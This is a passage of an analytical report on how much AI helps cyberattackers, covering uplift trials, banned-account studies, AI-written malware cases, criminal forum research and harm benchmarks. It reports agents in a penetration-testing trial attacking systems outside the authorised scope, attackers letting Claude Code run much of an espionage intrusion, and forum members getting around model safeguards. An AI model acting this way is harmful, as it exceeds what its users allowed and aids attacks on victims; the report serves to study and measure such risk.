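A gain of 18 points would matter a great deal if it were real. Whether a trial can distinguish it from luck depends on the number of people in each group and on how many succeed without AI. Suppose RAND's trial had 78 novices, 39 with AI and 39 without, and that 19 of the first group and 12 of the second completed the easiest chain. The rates are 48.7% and 30.8%, a gap of 17.9 points. The uncertainty in the gap is

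standard error = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*] = √[(0.250 + 0.213)/39] ≈ 0.109

The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 39. If AI made no difference, about one trial in ten would produce a gap at least this large in one direction or the other. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if that figure is below one in twenty.

A gain of a given size is also harder to confirm when success rates are near 50%, because they vary more from one sample to the next than rates near zero. If only one of the 39 unaided novices had finished and eight of the 39 with AI, the gap would again be 17.9 points, but luck would produce a gap like that only about 3% of the time.

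Before a trial starts, researchers can calculate its power, which is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size. For 80% power at the usual threshold, each group needs roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 48% | 18 points | About 110 |
| 50% | 55% | 5 points | About 1,560 |
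| 0.2% | 2% | 1.8 points | About 520 |

With 39 participants in each group, a real rise from 30% to 48% would be statistically significant less than 40% of the time. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. A trial of that size, split evenly into two groups, can reliably detect a gain of about 26 percentage points from a base of 30%, but would miss most smaller gains.

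Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, so the true success rate on them is uncertain. If none of 78 AI users complete a chain, the true rate could still be as high as 3.8%, which could mean thousands of successes if enough novices tried. The RAND trial is therefore good evidence that 2025 chatbots did not turn most novices into capable attackers within eight hours, but much weaker evidence that the chatbots gave no useful help.

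### Counting steps instead of completed attacks

Researchers can learn more from the same number of participants by recording how far each one gets. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues did this with script kiddies, opportunistic attackers with little skill who mostly rely on other people's code. They built eight tasks covering five ATT&CK tactics, each simple and cheap enough for a novice to attempt, and had experts confirm that the steps were feasible. These tasks are closer to what many malware authors do than exploit development is.

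In the human study, 38 novices made 101 attempts, some with code written by mid-2025 models and others with only the internet. On average, the novices completed 0.88 more steps in attempts with the code (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). The gain was statistically significant, but it could be anything from trivial to almost two steps.

The group with AI code did better on seven of the eight tasks. If AI made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would happen about 7% of the time. Che and colleagues also combined the task results in a meta-analysis and estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen assisted novice would get further than an unassisted one, where 50% means no difference. The interval, from 46% to 72%, includes 50%. The two analyses are compatible. With only eight tasks, there is decent evidence of a gain on these tasks but less certainty that it would carry over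 to others.

It is hard to estimate how many more attacks novices would complete from how many more steps they complete. Suppose an attack has six steps and a novice has a 70% chance of passing each one. The novice completes 2.1 steps on average and finishes the attack 12% of the time. If AI guarantees only the first step, the novice completes 0.88 more steps on average and finishes 17% of the time. If AI instead raises the chance at every step to 80%, the novice completes 0.89 more steps on average but finishes 26% of the time. RAND's onboarding pattern looks more like the case where AI helps only with the first step.

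The ten models that Che and colleagues tested rarely refused to help during the tasks, even though they recognised safety concerns in a separate evaluation. Models refused RAND's participants much more often. The tasks and the way people worked with the models differed, so a refusal rate from one study is a poor guide to how much refusals delay real attackers.

### Claude Code on the same challenges

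RAND's trial was out of date by the time it was published. A month later, in June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues reported that Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, had solved all the trial's challenges for less than $20 in total. A person had to step in only when a program froze.

The models were newer, they ran as agents instead of chatbots, and researchers operated them in place of volunteers. RAND observed only two of the eight possible combinations of these factors, and those two differ in all three, so the results can't show how much each change contributed.

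Newer models probably explain much of the improvement. On AISI's simulated company network, Opus 4.6 got several times as far as GPT-4o with the same token budget. Evidence from biology also suggests that bad advice held novices back in 2025. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) analysed transcripts from a laboratory trial and found that the models had often been wrong and that 2026 models gave more accurate advice.

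Agents also remove work that a novice can easily get wrong. Someone using a chatbot has to run each command, recognise which part of the output matters and describe it to the model. An agent reads the output directly and can try again dozens of times. RAND could measure how much this helps by giving one group of novices a 2026 model as a chatbot and another group the same model as an agent.

The retest also wasn't a second randomised trial. No novices took part, and the simple prompts only imitated them, so nobody observed whether a novice would have given Claude Code a suitable instruction, noticed a frozen program or stopped too early. In at least one case, a model also used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money.

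Even so, the retest changes how we should interpret the trial. A novice who can install Claude Code and give it roughly the same prompts should get roughly the same result on challenges like these, which would be a much larger gain than 18 points. Newer models have since also beaten AISI's much harder Zero Energy range.

### Experienced testers with a coding agent

The best evidence on people working with agents comes from China. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, in which a company authorises someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. They paired participants with similar experience and randomly chose one member of each pair to have AI. The AI was Claude Code running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They chose this model partly because it seldom refused authorised work.

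Each tester had eight hours and a separate copy of the same network. They started with one address and a list of what they were allowed to attack. A few machines were exposed to the internet, and the rest were on three internal networks that testers could reach only by breaking through the outer layer. Experts then checked every reported finding against recordings of the testers' work.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
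|---|---|---|
| Valid findings, mean | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Valid findings, median | 14 | 2 |
| Serious findings (high or critical), mean | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Severity score, median | 56.5 | 13 |
| Severity score, best tester | 135 | 158 |
| Testers with a finding on an internal machine | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The tester with AI had more findings and a higher score in 18 of the 20 pairs. If AI made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 2,500 trials. Only 15% of testers without AI got into the internal network, compared with 65% of those with it. If we ignore the pairing, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is about 24 to 76 points. The trial could be small because the effect was so large. By the formula above, about 11 people in each group are enough to detect a rise from 15% to 65%.

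For attackers, reaching the internal network matters more than the number of weaknesses found. A criminal needs one way in and then access to something valuable, so ten more weaknesses on an outer server may be worth nothing. The agent made reaching the internal network more than four times as likely. The model cost roughly $7.50 per tester, about 5% of what the testers were paid.

The choice of control group complicates the comparison, a problem that Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also raised. In a separate survey by Yu and colleagues, 159 of 167 people with testing experience had used AI for such work in the past year. If the trial's participants were similar, the control group had to give up a tool it was used to and may have done worse than it would have before AI existed. The trial measures how much worse testers would do today without AI, so it could overstate how much AI has improved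 their work.

### What the people contributed

Yu and colleagues also ran the agent once without a tester. It produced 22 valid findings, more than the average tester with AI, but none on an internal machine. They take this as a sign that people and AI together can go deeper than either alone. But a single run is weak evidence, because 7 of the 20 testers with AI also failed to get into an internal machine. An agent working alone that was just as good as they were would still fail about a third of the time.

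The records of what people did are more persuasive. On its own, the agent kept working on one web application without success. A tester whose agent had stalled on the same application told it to switch to another, and the agent then got into the internal network. Another tester's agent concluded that it had no options left, but it got through after the tester asked it to search more widely. A third tester's agent reached a similar conclusion, and the tester accepted it and stopped.

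The median tester intervened 44 times, and testers who intervened more often tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.70). Of two testers who each used about 500 million tokens, one intervened 14 times and scored 12, while the other intervened 83 times and scored 135. These figures don't prove that intervening helps, since a tester who is making progress also has more to tell the agent. But a novice would probably struggle to know when an agent had given up too early, and the trial included no novices.

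Working with the same model also made the testers' attacks more alike. Of the 13 testers with AI who reached the internal network, 12 entered through the same application. Two unaided testers got in through a network gateway, a route that no AI user managed to exploit. Unaided testers made 16 findings that nobody with AI made, 11 of them serious. If criminals rely on the same few models, a defender who first runs one of those models against their own network may find the entry point that most of the criminals would choose.

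The agents often went outside the authorised area. Fifteen testers with AI attacked or scanned something off limits, compared with two without it, and four of the 15 accounted for most of the 505 such actions. This would not be a mistake for an attacker, who has no authorised area. But the trial did not score stealth, and each unnecessary scan gives a defender another chance to notice the intrusion.

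Agents working alone have done better in other tests. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* reports that an agent system called ARTEMIS found nine valid vulnerabilities on a university network of about 8,000 machines and outperformed nine of ten professionals. Some versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a human tester. The result is relevant to somebody with money and no skill, who could run the agent instead of hiring a professional, though it doesn't measure how much agents help professionals.

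### Whether AI narrows the gap between novices and experts

The main danger is a larger number of capable attackers if AI helps weak attackers most, or more activity by already capable groups if it helps strong ones most. RAND's results suggest that it helps weak attackers more, with gains of 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants, but the difference between these gains is more uncertain than either gain. With the group sizes and success rates assumed earlier, the 13-point difference has an interval from about −18 to +44 points. A trial would need roughly 1,800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

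Che and colleagues found that weaker performers gained more than stronger ones. Among novices who completed tasks both with and without AI code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this may be regression to the mean. People who do badly once, partly through bad luck, tend to do better next time even without help, and top performers tend to do worse. A third group that attempted tasks twice without AI would show how much of the 47% is due to this effect.

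The trial by Yu and colleagues fits the same pattern. AI more than quadrupled the median score, but the highest scorer worked without it. Hack The Box's contest fits only partly, because AI seems to have helped weaker teams solve more challenges and stronger teams solve them faster.

The difficulty of the task also affects who appears to gain. In a simple model, a person's chance of success depends on skill minus difficulty:

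*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(difficulty − skill))

Give novices a skill of −1 and technical people a skill of 1, and suppose AI adds exactly 1 to both.

| Task | Novice without AI | Novice with AI | Gain | Technical person without AI | Technical person with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (difficulty −1) | 50% | 73% | 23 points | 88% | 95% | 7 points |
| Hard (difficulty 3) | 2% | 5% | 3 points | 12% | 27% | 15 points |

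AI helps both people equally in this model, but it narrows the gap between them on the easy task and widens it on the hard one. RAND's gains of 18 and 5 points come from the easiest of its three chains, where the model would predict a larger gain for novices even if AI helped everyone equally. A trial would need tasks at several levels of difficulty to show whether AI really helps novices more.

When an agent can finish a task alone, a novice and an expert who give it the same task should get about the same result. On RAND's challenges, novices who can install Claude Code may already do almost as well as experts. Experts still have an advantage on harder targets such as the network in the Chinese trial, where the outcome sometimes depended on a tester recognising that the agent was wrong to stop.

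## Observed misuse: banned accounts, malware samples and incidents

Trials measure what volunteers can do with an agent on targets that researchers chose. AI companies, security firms and criminologists have recorded what real attackers do with AI, but these records have no control group, so we have to judge what each attacker would have done without AI. Often they would have downloaded an existing tool instead.

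### What 832 banned users asked for

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. The team summarised what each user did, extracted the techniques and matched them to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, producing 13,873 observations.

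| Use of AI | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Bypassing or disabling security tools | 54.9% |
| Spreading to other machines | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

About 80% of the users had misused Claude Code, so most of the misuse involved a coding agent. Much of it was ordinary malicious programming, which broker prices, bounties and time-to-exploit do not measure.

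The 67.3% is a share of the accounts in the study, not of malware authors or even of all the accounts Anthropic banned. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to map. Someone who spends a week building a program with Claude leaves more detail than someone who asks two questions, so the selection probably favours people who write code. The category also includes tools for avoiding recognition by websites and for managing many accounts automatically, which a fraudster could use without infecting anyone's computer. Guru and colleagues don't report how many of the 560 got a working program, or how many used one on a victim.

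### Why the risk scores rose

The study gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points depend on the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 on how much the model and interface could help, and up to 30 on actual or potential consequences. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

Guru and colleagues add the three parts instead of multiplying them, so that someone who builds working malware but has no known victim still gets a substantial score. They accept that the total therefore doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The total may also rise when an attacker does nothing new, because a better model's response to the same request can presumably score higher.

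Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. There were 0.50 riskier accounts for every low-risk one in the first half of the year and 1.28 in the second. Better detection could explain the whole change only if Anthropic had become about 2.5 times better at catching riskier users relative to low-risk ones. That is a large improvement for six months, so I expect some of the rise to be real, but the study can't separate a real rise from better detection. It also reports shares for each half-year, not the number of accounts, so the rise doesn't show that there were more attackers.

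Requests to develop malware and other tools became less common, while requests to list the accounts on a compromised system became more common. This suggests that some users had moved from preparing attacks to carrying them out.

Technical sophistication still predicts risk, but only weakly. Its correlation with the rest of the score is 0.28, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers no longer need much skill to do dangerous things with AI. However, Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and tools, and an expert who delegates to an agent may type the same short requests as a novice. Mistaking one for the other weakens the correlation. The score also measures how worrying the use of AI was, not how much damage the attacker did, so the result doesn't show that unskilled attackers are now as harmful as skilled ones.

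One espionage group received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 ATT&CK techniques, fewer than several low-risk users, but it had connected Claude Code to free hacking tools and let the agent run much of the operation. The agent mapped networks, exploited a web server, collected passwords and keys, and moved through a victim's cloud systems. People set the direction and controlled the final download of data. The group attacked government and infrastructure targets in several countries, so it could presumably have found human operators. The agent probably helped mainly by supplying labour, which would let the same number of people attack more targets.

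### The first known AI-built zero-day

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes attackers developed with AI. Prominent criminal groups had planned to use it against many victims at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, in a popular open-source program for administering computers through a web page. Google reported the flaw to the program's maker, which has since patched it.

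The main evidence that AI was used is the style of the code. The exploit was a script with detailed help menus, many explanatory comments like those in a programming tutorial, and an invented but official-looking severity score for the flaw. A criminal has little reason to add tutorial comments to their own exploit, and even less to invent a score. Google has "high confidence" that a model helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, but it doesn't believe the model was its own Gemini.

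The script's style is good evidence that a model wrote it, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. Google points out that the flaw was a logic error, a kind that language models are good at finding and fuzzers usually miss. But a person could have found it by reading the code, then asked a model to write the exploit. Google doesn't identify the model or say how much guidance it needed.

It is also unclear how much harm the exploit would have done, since it worked only for somebody who already had a valid password. Google says its intervention "may have prevented" the attack, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals' own implementation errors probably interfered as well.

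Without AI, these groups could have tried to buy an exploit. In the same month, a seller on an underground forum was asking $80,000 for a Joomla zero-day, and an exploit that requires a password would presumably cost less. AI therefore saved an established gang a useful amount of money but didn't give it access to something it could never have had, and a poorer group would have gained more from the same help.

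### Malware from three kinds of attacker

In June 2026, the security company Huntress investigated an intruder who had logged in to a company's network with stolen credentials. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes the script that the intruder then ran to list the network's users, computers and groups. The script was titled "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED", and seems to have come from a chatbot after repeated requests for fixes. It still contained a placeholder where a server's name should have been.

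Free tools for mapping Windows networks have existed for years, so AI helped this intruder with a stage that was already easy, and they could have managed without it. One advantage of a newly written script is that antivirus software has no stored signature for it. The intruder got in with the stolen password and copied the data out with legitimate cloud tools.

FunkSec, a ransomware program from January 2025, is a more ambitious example. It switches off Windows' built-in antivirus, deletes backup copies and displays a ransom note. Several researchers think a language model wrote part of it, according to *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), a report by Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 counts seven versions built within six days, though it lists eight samples. The team takes this pace as a sign of AI, but the sign is weak,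 since a programmer can change a few lines and rebuild a program several times a day.

The developer could instead have rented ransomware, usually in return for a share of the ransoms. AI may have let them build their own product sooner and with less programming skill. That could matter a great deal to a newcomer whom established ransomware groups would not accept as a partner. Palo Alto's software detected every version that ran on its customers' machines, so AI did not make the program hard to stop.

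Google found AI-written code in CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two malware families that suspected Russian groups used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain large amounts of harmless code that helps hide the malicious code. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks 32 times whether the computer is on daylight saving time. Comments in CANFAIL say that certain blocks are unused, which someone trying to hide malicious code probably wouldn't have written by hand.

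A state group can already write its own filler code or generate it with older tools. AI makes the filler faster to produce and perhaps more convincing, so the group can disguise new versions of its malware more often.

### Agents in live attacks

By autumn 2026, attackers were also using agents to carry out attacks. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the framework Google found for turning patches into exploits, called exploit_agent, also launches them. It was running on a server that held notes in Russian. Google says this is the first time it has seen attackers automate the whole process without a human in the loop.

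The server also held data stolen from victims, but the operator may have used other attack tools on the server to steal it. Markovic gives no success rate for the agent, and a note in a configuration file called it a pilot. A skilled attacker could have done the same work by hand, though for fewer applications. Many of the agent's attempts probably fail, since Google also warns of large numbers of AI-written exploits that don't work.

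Unit 42 describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used the DeepSeek model to find targets, obtain exploit tools and start attacks without human intervention. The attacker also exploited systems manually, and only the manual work had confirmed impact. Counting the whole campaign as a success for AI would therefore exaggerate what the agent achieved.

Other attackers use ready-made agent systems that developers published for legitimate security testing. The best known is ARTEX. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using it since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals and other organisations. Google says tools of this kind sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to detect. Novices can download these systems just as they have always downloaded scripts, but the systems can change tactics when something fails.

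### Recognising AI-written code

All these cases depend on somebody noticing that the attacker used AI. Comments and odd formatting are visible in scripts, but compiling a program into machine code removes its comments, and careful attackers can delete them. Google's exploit, the network-mapping script and CANFAIL all contained readable signs of AI. FunkSec is a compiled program, so Unit 42 had to rely on build dates and project names.

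Suppose AI wrote a share *a* of all malware. Researchers find signs of AI in a share *h* of the AI-written programs and, by mistake, in a share *f* of the others. The share they label as AI-written is then

*s* = *a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × *f*, so *a* = (*s* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

Suppose researchers label 5% of malware as AI-written. If they correctly label 30% of AI-written samples (*h*) and wrongly label 2% of the rest (*f*), the true share is about 11%. If malware authors clean up their code so that *h* is only 10%, the true share is about 38%. Google and Unit 42 publish neither *h* nor *f*, so we can't correct their counts. The labelled share could fall while AI use grows if more authors clean up their code.

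Unit 42 collected 405 samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 of them, or 3%, on its customers' machines. Most of the others were demonstrations, security tests or conventional malware with an AI company's name attached. This is good evidence that public collections of AI malware exaggerate the threat from the samples in them.

Unit 42's collection is poor evidence of how much malware AI writes. Unit 42 included anything with an AI theme, and one of the 12 qualified because it arrived alongside AI-branded lures. AI-written malware that looked ordinary would not be in the collection. The data from customers' machines also end in June 2025, more than a year before the report came out and before most of today's agents existed.

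### What criminals say on forums

Forum posts can show what offenders think AI is good for and whether they make money from it. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million underground posts and found 97,895 AI-related threads started between November 2022 and December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of these, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

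Forum members often discussed AI but seldom described using it to attack computers. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a model discovering a vulnerability or meaningfully improving a malicious payload. Skilled programmers used models to write routine code and look up errors, often for lawful work. Novices found little use for models, partly because they could not tell why the code failed. Chatbots sold as having no safeguards attracted many requests for free access but hardly any reports of success.

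The study also shows what forum members can use instead of AI. Scripts, exploits and instructions already circulate on the forums, for sale or for free, and for most novices a tested script is better than a new one they don't understand. Safeguards also make mainstream models less convenient to use. From late 2024, members complained that ways around the safeguards usually stopped working within days or a week.

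The clearest commercial uses were in spam and fraud, such as filling websites with text to earn advertising money or writing to victims of romance scams. These schemes often earned only a few hundred dollars a week and still needed a lot of manual work. AI also took business away from website spammers, who lost visitors to Google's AI summaries, and from romance scammers, who complained that lonely people were talking to chatbots instead.

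An update to July 2026 found that members began using Claude widely for general programming in January. Many announced a finished project and then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Hughes and colleagues describe AI coding help as a new baseline, not something that multiplies profits. If every competitor can write software faster, prices fall and the author keeps little of the saving.

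For the update, the researchers read 575 threads, 548 of them selected by a language model. They had found earlier that this kind of selection overrepresents discussions of AI coding. It probably makes AI coding look more common than it was, but it also makes the lack of advanced attacks more convincing, since discussions of such attacks should have been among the easiest to find. The model's narrower labels can't be used to measure adoption. It labeled 1.9% of the earlier threads as describing personal use of AI coding, but the researchers found that it almost always chose the wrong category.

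One objection is that people who profit from AI have good reason to keep quiet, and that serious gangs don't use open forums. Hughes and colleagues reply that if a method worked, tools and guides for it would soon have been on sale, as happened with earlier methods. This argument is reasonable for the years up to 2025 but weaker for 2026, because such a market takes time to form and their data end a month before the FBI's earliest date for attacks with ARTEX.

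The forum study and Anthropic's count of 560 malware developers can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Somebody who asks Claude for a password stealer counts as a malware developer in Anthropic's data even if an equally good one was available on a forum. Forum members thought AI mainly helped people who could already program, while Guru and colleagues found that skill had little to do with how risky somebody's use of AI was. These findings are also compatible, because a novice can make alarming requests without getting much out of the answers.

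### Who is missing from the records

An AI company sees only its own users, so Anthropic's study could not include the attacker who used DeepSeek or anyone running an open model privately. Attackers who worry about getting caught have the most reason to run an open model privately.

Banned users may also be more careless than malicious users who avoid detection. Suppose a company has 1,000 malicious novices and 100 malicious experts among its users, and catches 40% of the novices and 5% of the experts. Experts would make up 9% of the malicious users but about 1% of the banned accounts. Experts could instead be overrepresented if investigators spend most of their time on the most dangerous users.

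The number of banned accounts also doesn't measure the number of attackers. Google's May report describes attackers who register accounts automatically and move from one to the next to avoid usage limits. One group could therefore be counted many times, and a group that came back after a ban would look like a new attacker.

### Whether attacks have increased

Installed attack tools can be counted without relying on AI companies to catch anyone. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. About 90% first appeared after the code's removal from GitHub, the site where developers share software, so the removal did not stop it from spreading. The count is good evidence of rapid adoption, but it doesn't show how many attackers use ARTEX. Some of the panels must belong to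 legitimate testers, one operator can use several internet addresses, and careful attackers would not leave a panel exposed.

To find an effect on attackers as a whole, we need counts of harm that don't depend on detecting AI, such as intrusions, ransomware victims or ransom payments. These counts include harm by attackers who use open models and by those who leave no trace of AI in their code. But they also change for many reasons other than AI, including police operations and better reporting.

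Google's count of exploited zero-days comes closest to showing a jump. It reached 22 in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. A month with 22 would be extremely rare if zero-days arrived independently at the 2025 rate, but they often come in groups because one campaign can use several. One month is also too little data to establish a trend, and the count doesn't show how many of the 22 involved AI.

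Mandiant wrote that in 2025 the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and systemic failures. AI could have contributed to these intrusions, since an agent can help an attacker exploit a stolen password or an unpatched server. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, described a continuing wave of agent activity that is low in sophistication but high in volume and pace. Whitehouse is the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and presumably sees many incidents that never become public, but gives no figures.

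Attackers have clearly adopted agents, but no published count shows how many additional successful attacks have resulted. As with time-to-exploit, a useful test would compare attacks that agents should make easier with ones they should affect less. ARTEX and similar tools attack servers with known flaws, but they don't phone help desks to request password resets. If agents are causing many more break-ins, the number that begin with an exploit should now be growing much faster than the number that begin with a phone call. Voice cloning could also make phone fraud easier, in which case the comparison would understate the effect of AI.

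## Harm benchmarks and what their scores predict

Records of real attacks appear months after a model's release, but developers have to judge the model before anyone can misuse it. One quick way to do this is to run a harm benchmark, a fixed set of malicious requests. The resulting harm score measures how often the model complies or how usable its harmful output is. The requests are for things like ransomware and password stealers, which are closer to what malware authors want than the flags in hacking contests. But a higher score does not necessarily mean that a model helps criminals more.

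### From a request to a score

Researchers build a malicious-code benchmark by collecting requests, such as one for a program that records what a victim types. They send each request to a model and note whether it refuses. A judge, usually another language model with written instructions, then rates the replies that comply. Some researchers also run the code. Four widely used benchmarks differ in how many of these steps they include.

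Meta's CyberSecEval mainly measures whether models comply with requests for help with cyberattacks. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reports that the first version has 1,000 of these requests, 100 for each of ten ATT&CK categories. The second version added a false refusal rate, which is how often a model refuses harmless security questions that resemble malicious ones. Without it, a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe.

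*RMCBench* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) contains 473 requests based on malicious programs from GitHub. GPT-4 labelled each reply as a refusal, harmful or unclear. Written guidance counted as harmful even if it contained no code. Eleven models refused 28.7% of the requests on average. The researchers checked 269 of GPT-4's labels by hand and reported an accuracy of 96.2%, but their table shows only 237 correct labels, or 88%. Most of the errors overstated the harm. Of the 195 replies that GPT-4 labelled harmful, 27 were unclear, and some of those contained only meaningless fragments of code.

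In *RedCode*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked models to write malicious functions from 160 descriptions. GPT-4 graded the code from 0 to 5, and antivirus products scanned it. The antivirus products flagged only 5.6% of the best agent's programs as malicious. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that AI-written malware is much less malicious than human-written malware. But malware authors want antivirus products to miss their code, so an undetected program could be either harmless or well hidden.

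In the other part of RedCode, agents run risky code in a sealed environment, and a script checks the outcome, such as whether a sensitive file has disappeared. This method distinguishes refusals, failed attempts and successes, and is more reliable than a judge's opinion. But at least nine of the 25 types of test involve code that is merely buggy, so a high success rate is weak evidence that an agent would help malware authors.

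*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) scores agents on whole tasks, using 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, one of them cybercrime. The agent works with imitation tools, such as a fake search engine, and earns partial credit for each condition it meets, such as sending a message to the right address. GPT-4o scored 48.4% and the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 62.5%. The weaker model was rated more harmful because it refused 22% of the requests, compared with 49% for GPT-4o.

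All these results are for models from 2024 or earlier. *SEAM* (November 2026), which tested agents that operate software through its screens, shows that low scores can still mislead. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, at its high-effort setting, almost never took a harmful action, but in 94.7% of runs it reached the step limit, usually while stuck in a loop. Its low harm rate was therefore partly due to its failure to finish tasks.

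### The choice of requests

Young and Moody reviewed 13 sets of malicious-code requests, ranging from about 100 to 12,662 requests each. They concluded that refusal rates from different sets are not meaningfully comparable. None of the sets reports how well independent labellers agreed on what counts as a refusal.

Many benchmarks mix requests for working code with requests for information. Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, argue that these need separate scores, because a person still has to turn information into an attack. A model that refuses 90% of requests for dangerous information but only 30% of requests for malicious code would have a refusal rate of 60% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each and 30% on one with only code requests.

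The wording of the requests also makes a large difference. For *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) wrote 100 questions an attacker might ask an assistant during a day's work, each about a small technical task such as fixing a bug in a script. They compared three models' compliance on these questions with their compliance on two existing sets, from CyberSecEval 2 and HarmBench, a general benchmark of harmful requests. They also checked the answers to their own questions for correctness by looking for required terms or running the scripts.

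| Model | Complied, HarmBench | Complied, CyberSecEval 2 | Complied, new questions | Correct, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 50% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 45% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 60% | 90% | 33% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks very safe on HarmBench but almost completely compliant on Lukošiūtė and Swanda's new questions. They conclude that existing benchmarks use requests that are too obviously malicious. Many of their own questions also have honest uses, though, so a model that answers them isn't necessarily failing. Refusing a system administrator who asked one, for example, would often be wrong.

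The last column is more relevant to uplift, and it shows a different pattern from the others. Gemini complied most often on both existing benchmarks but gave the fewest correct answers.

### From a harm score to uplift

A compliant reply can help an attacker only if its output works. JAWS-Bench is a set of malicious requests for coding agents. According to Young and Moody's review, agents in its simplest setting accepted 61% of the requests but produced code that ran from start to finish for only 27%, less than half of those they accepted. Even code that runs may not do what the attacker wanted.

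The output also has to be better than what the attacker could find without AI. RMCBench's malicious programs came from GitHub projects with at least 200 stars, so anyone could download them. Its code-completion requests usually include a malicious program with a few lines missing (3.8 on average), and its translation requests include a complete program for the model to rewrite in another language. Models refused only 11.5% of these two kinds of request, where the user usually had most or all of the malware already, compared with 40.4% of requests that described a program in words.

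The user must also be able to deploy the code. A function that encrypts files covers only one stage of a ransomware attack. Even when the novices in *Script Kiddie Uplift* received code that models had already written, they completed less than one extra step on average.

Finally, the attacker must have needed the help. A gang with its own programmers may save a few hours, while someone who can't write malware or rent it could gain much more.

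These steps can be combined in a simple model. Let *c* be the chance that the AI complies, *w* the chance that its output works, *d* the chance that the user can deploy working code and *s* the chance that the user would have succeeded without AI. If a user whom the AI fails goes back to other methods, and the two routes succeed independently, then

uplift = (1 − *s*) × *c* × *w* × *d*

The table compares two invented models.

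| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Complies (*c*) | 95% | 60% |
| Output works if it complies (*w*) | 30% | 80% |
| User can deploy working code (*d*) | 50% | 50% |
| Success through the model (*c* × *w* × *d*) | 14% | 24% |
| Uplift if 40% would succeed without AI | 9 points | 14 points |
| Uplift if 90% would succeed without AI | 1.4 points | 2.4 points |

A compliance benchmark would rank model A as much more dangerous than model B, but model B provides about 1.7 times as much uplift because its code fails less often. Neither helps users much if they would nearly always succeed without it.

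Repeated attempts narrow the gap between models A and B. If each attempt is independent and the user can tell when the code works, five attempts give an 81% chance of working code from model A and 96% from model B. Coding agents can retry on their own, so benchmarks that allow only one reply may understate how much unreliable models help.

But a novice who can't tell that the code is broken might do worse with AI than without it. Suppose that 40% of users would succeed on their own, and that anyone who receives a reply relies on it and never tries another method. Success then falls to 16% with model A, because most users end up with code that doesn't work, and stays at 40% with model B. The assumption is extreme, but it fits the forum members who preferred a tested script to new code they didn't understand.

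RedCode reports a real case like that of models A and B. GPT-4o refused more of the requests to write malicious functions than DeepseekCoder did (19.4% versus 11.3%), but the judge also rated its code correct for a larger share of all requests (69.4% versus 49.4%). Among the requests that each model did not refuse, GPT-4o wrote correct code for about 86% and DeepseekCoder for about 56%.

The ranking reversed when the same models worked as agents, with DeepseekCoder scoring 79.4% and GPT-4o 72.5%. But the agents could see the judge's score and comments while they revised their code, feedback that no attacker would have, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to satisfy the judge. The share of programs that antivirus products recognised hardly changed.

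### Adding adoption and impact

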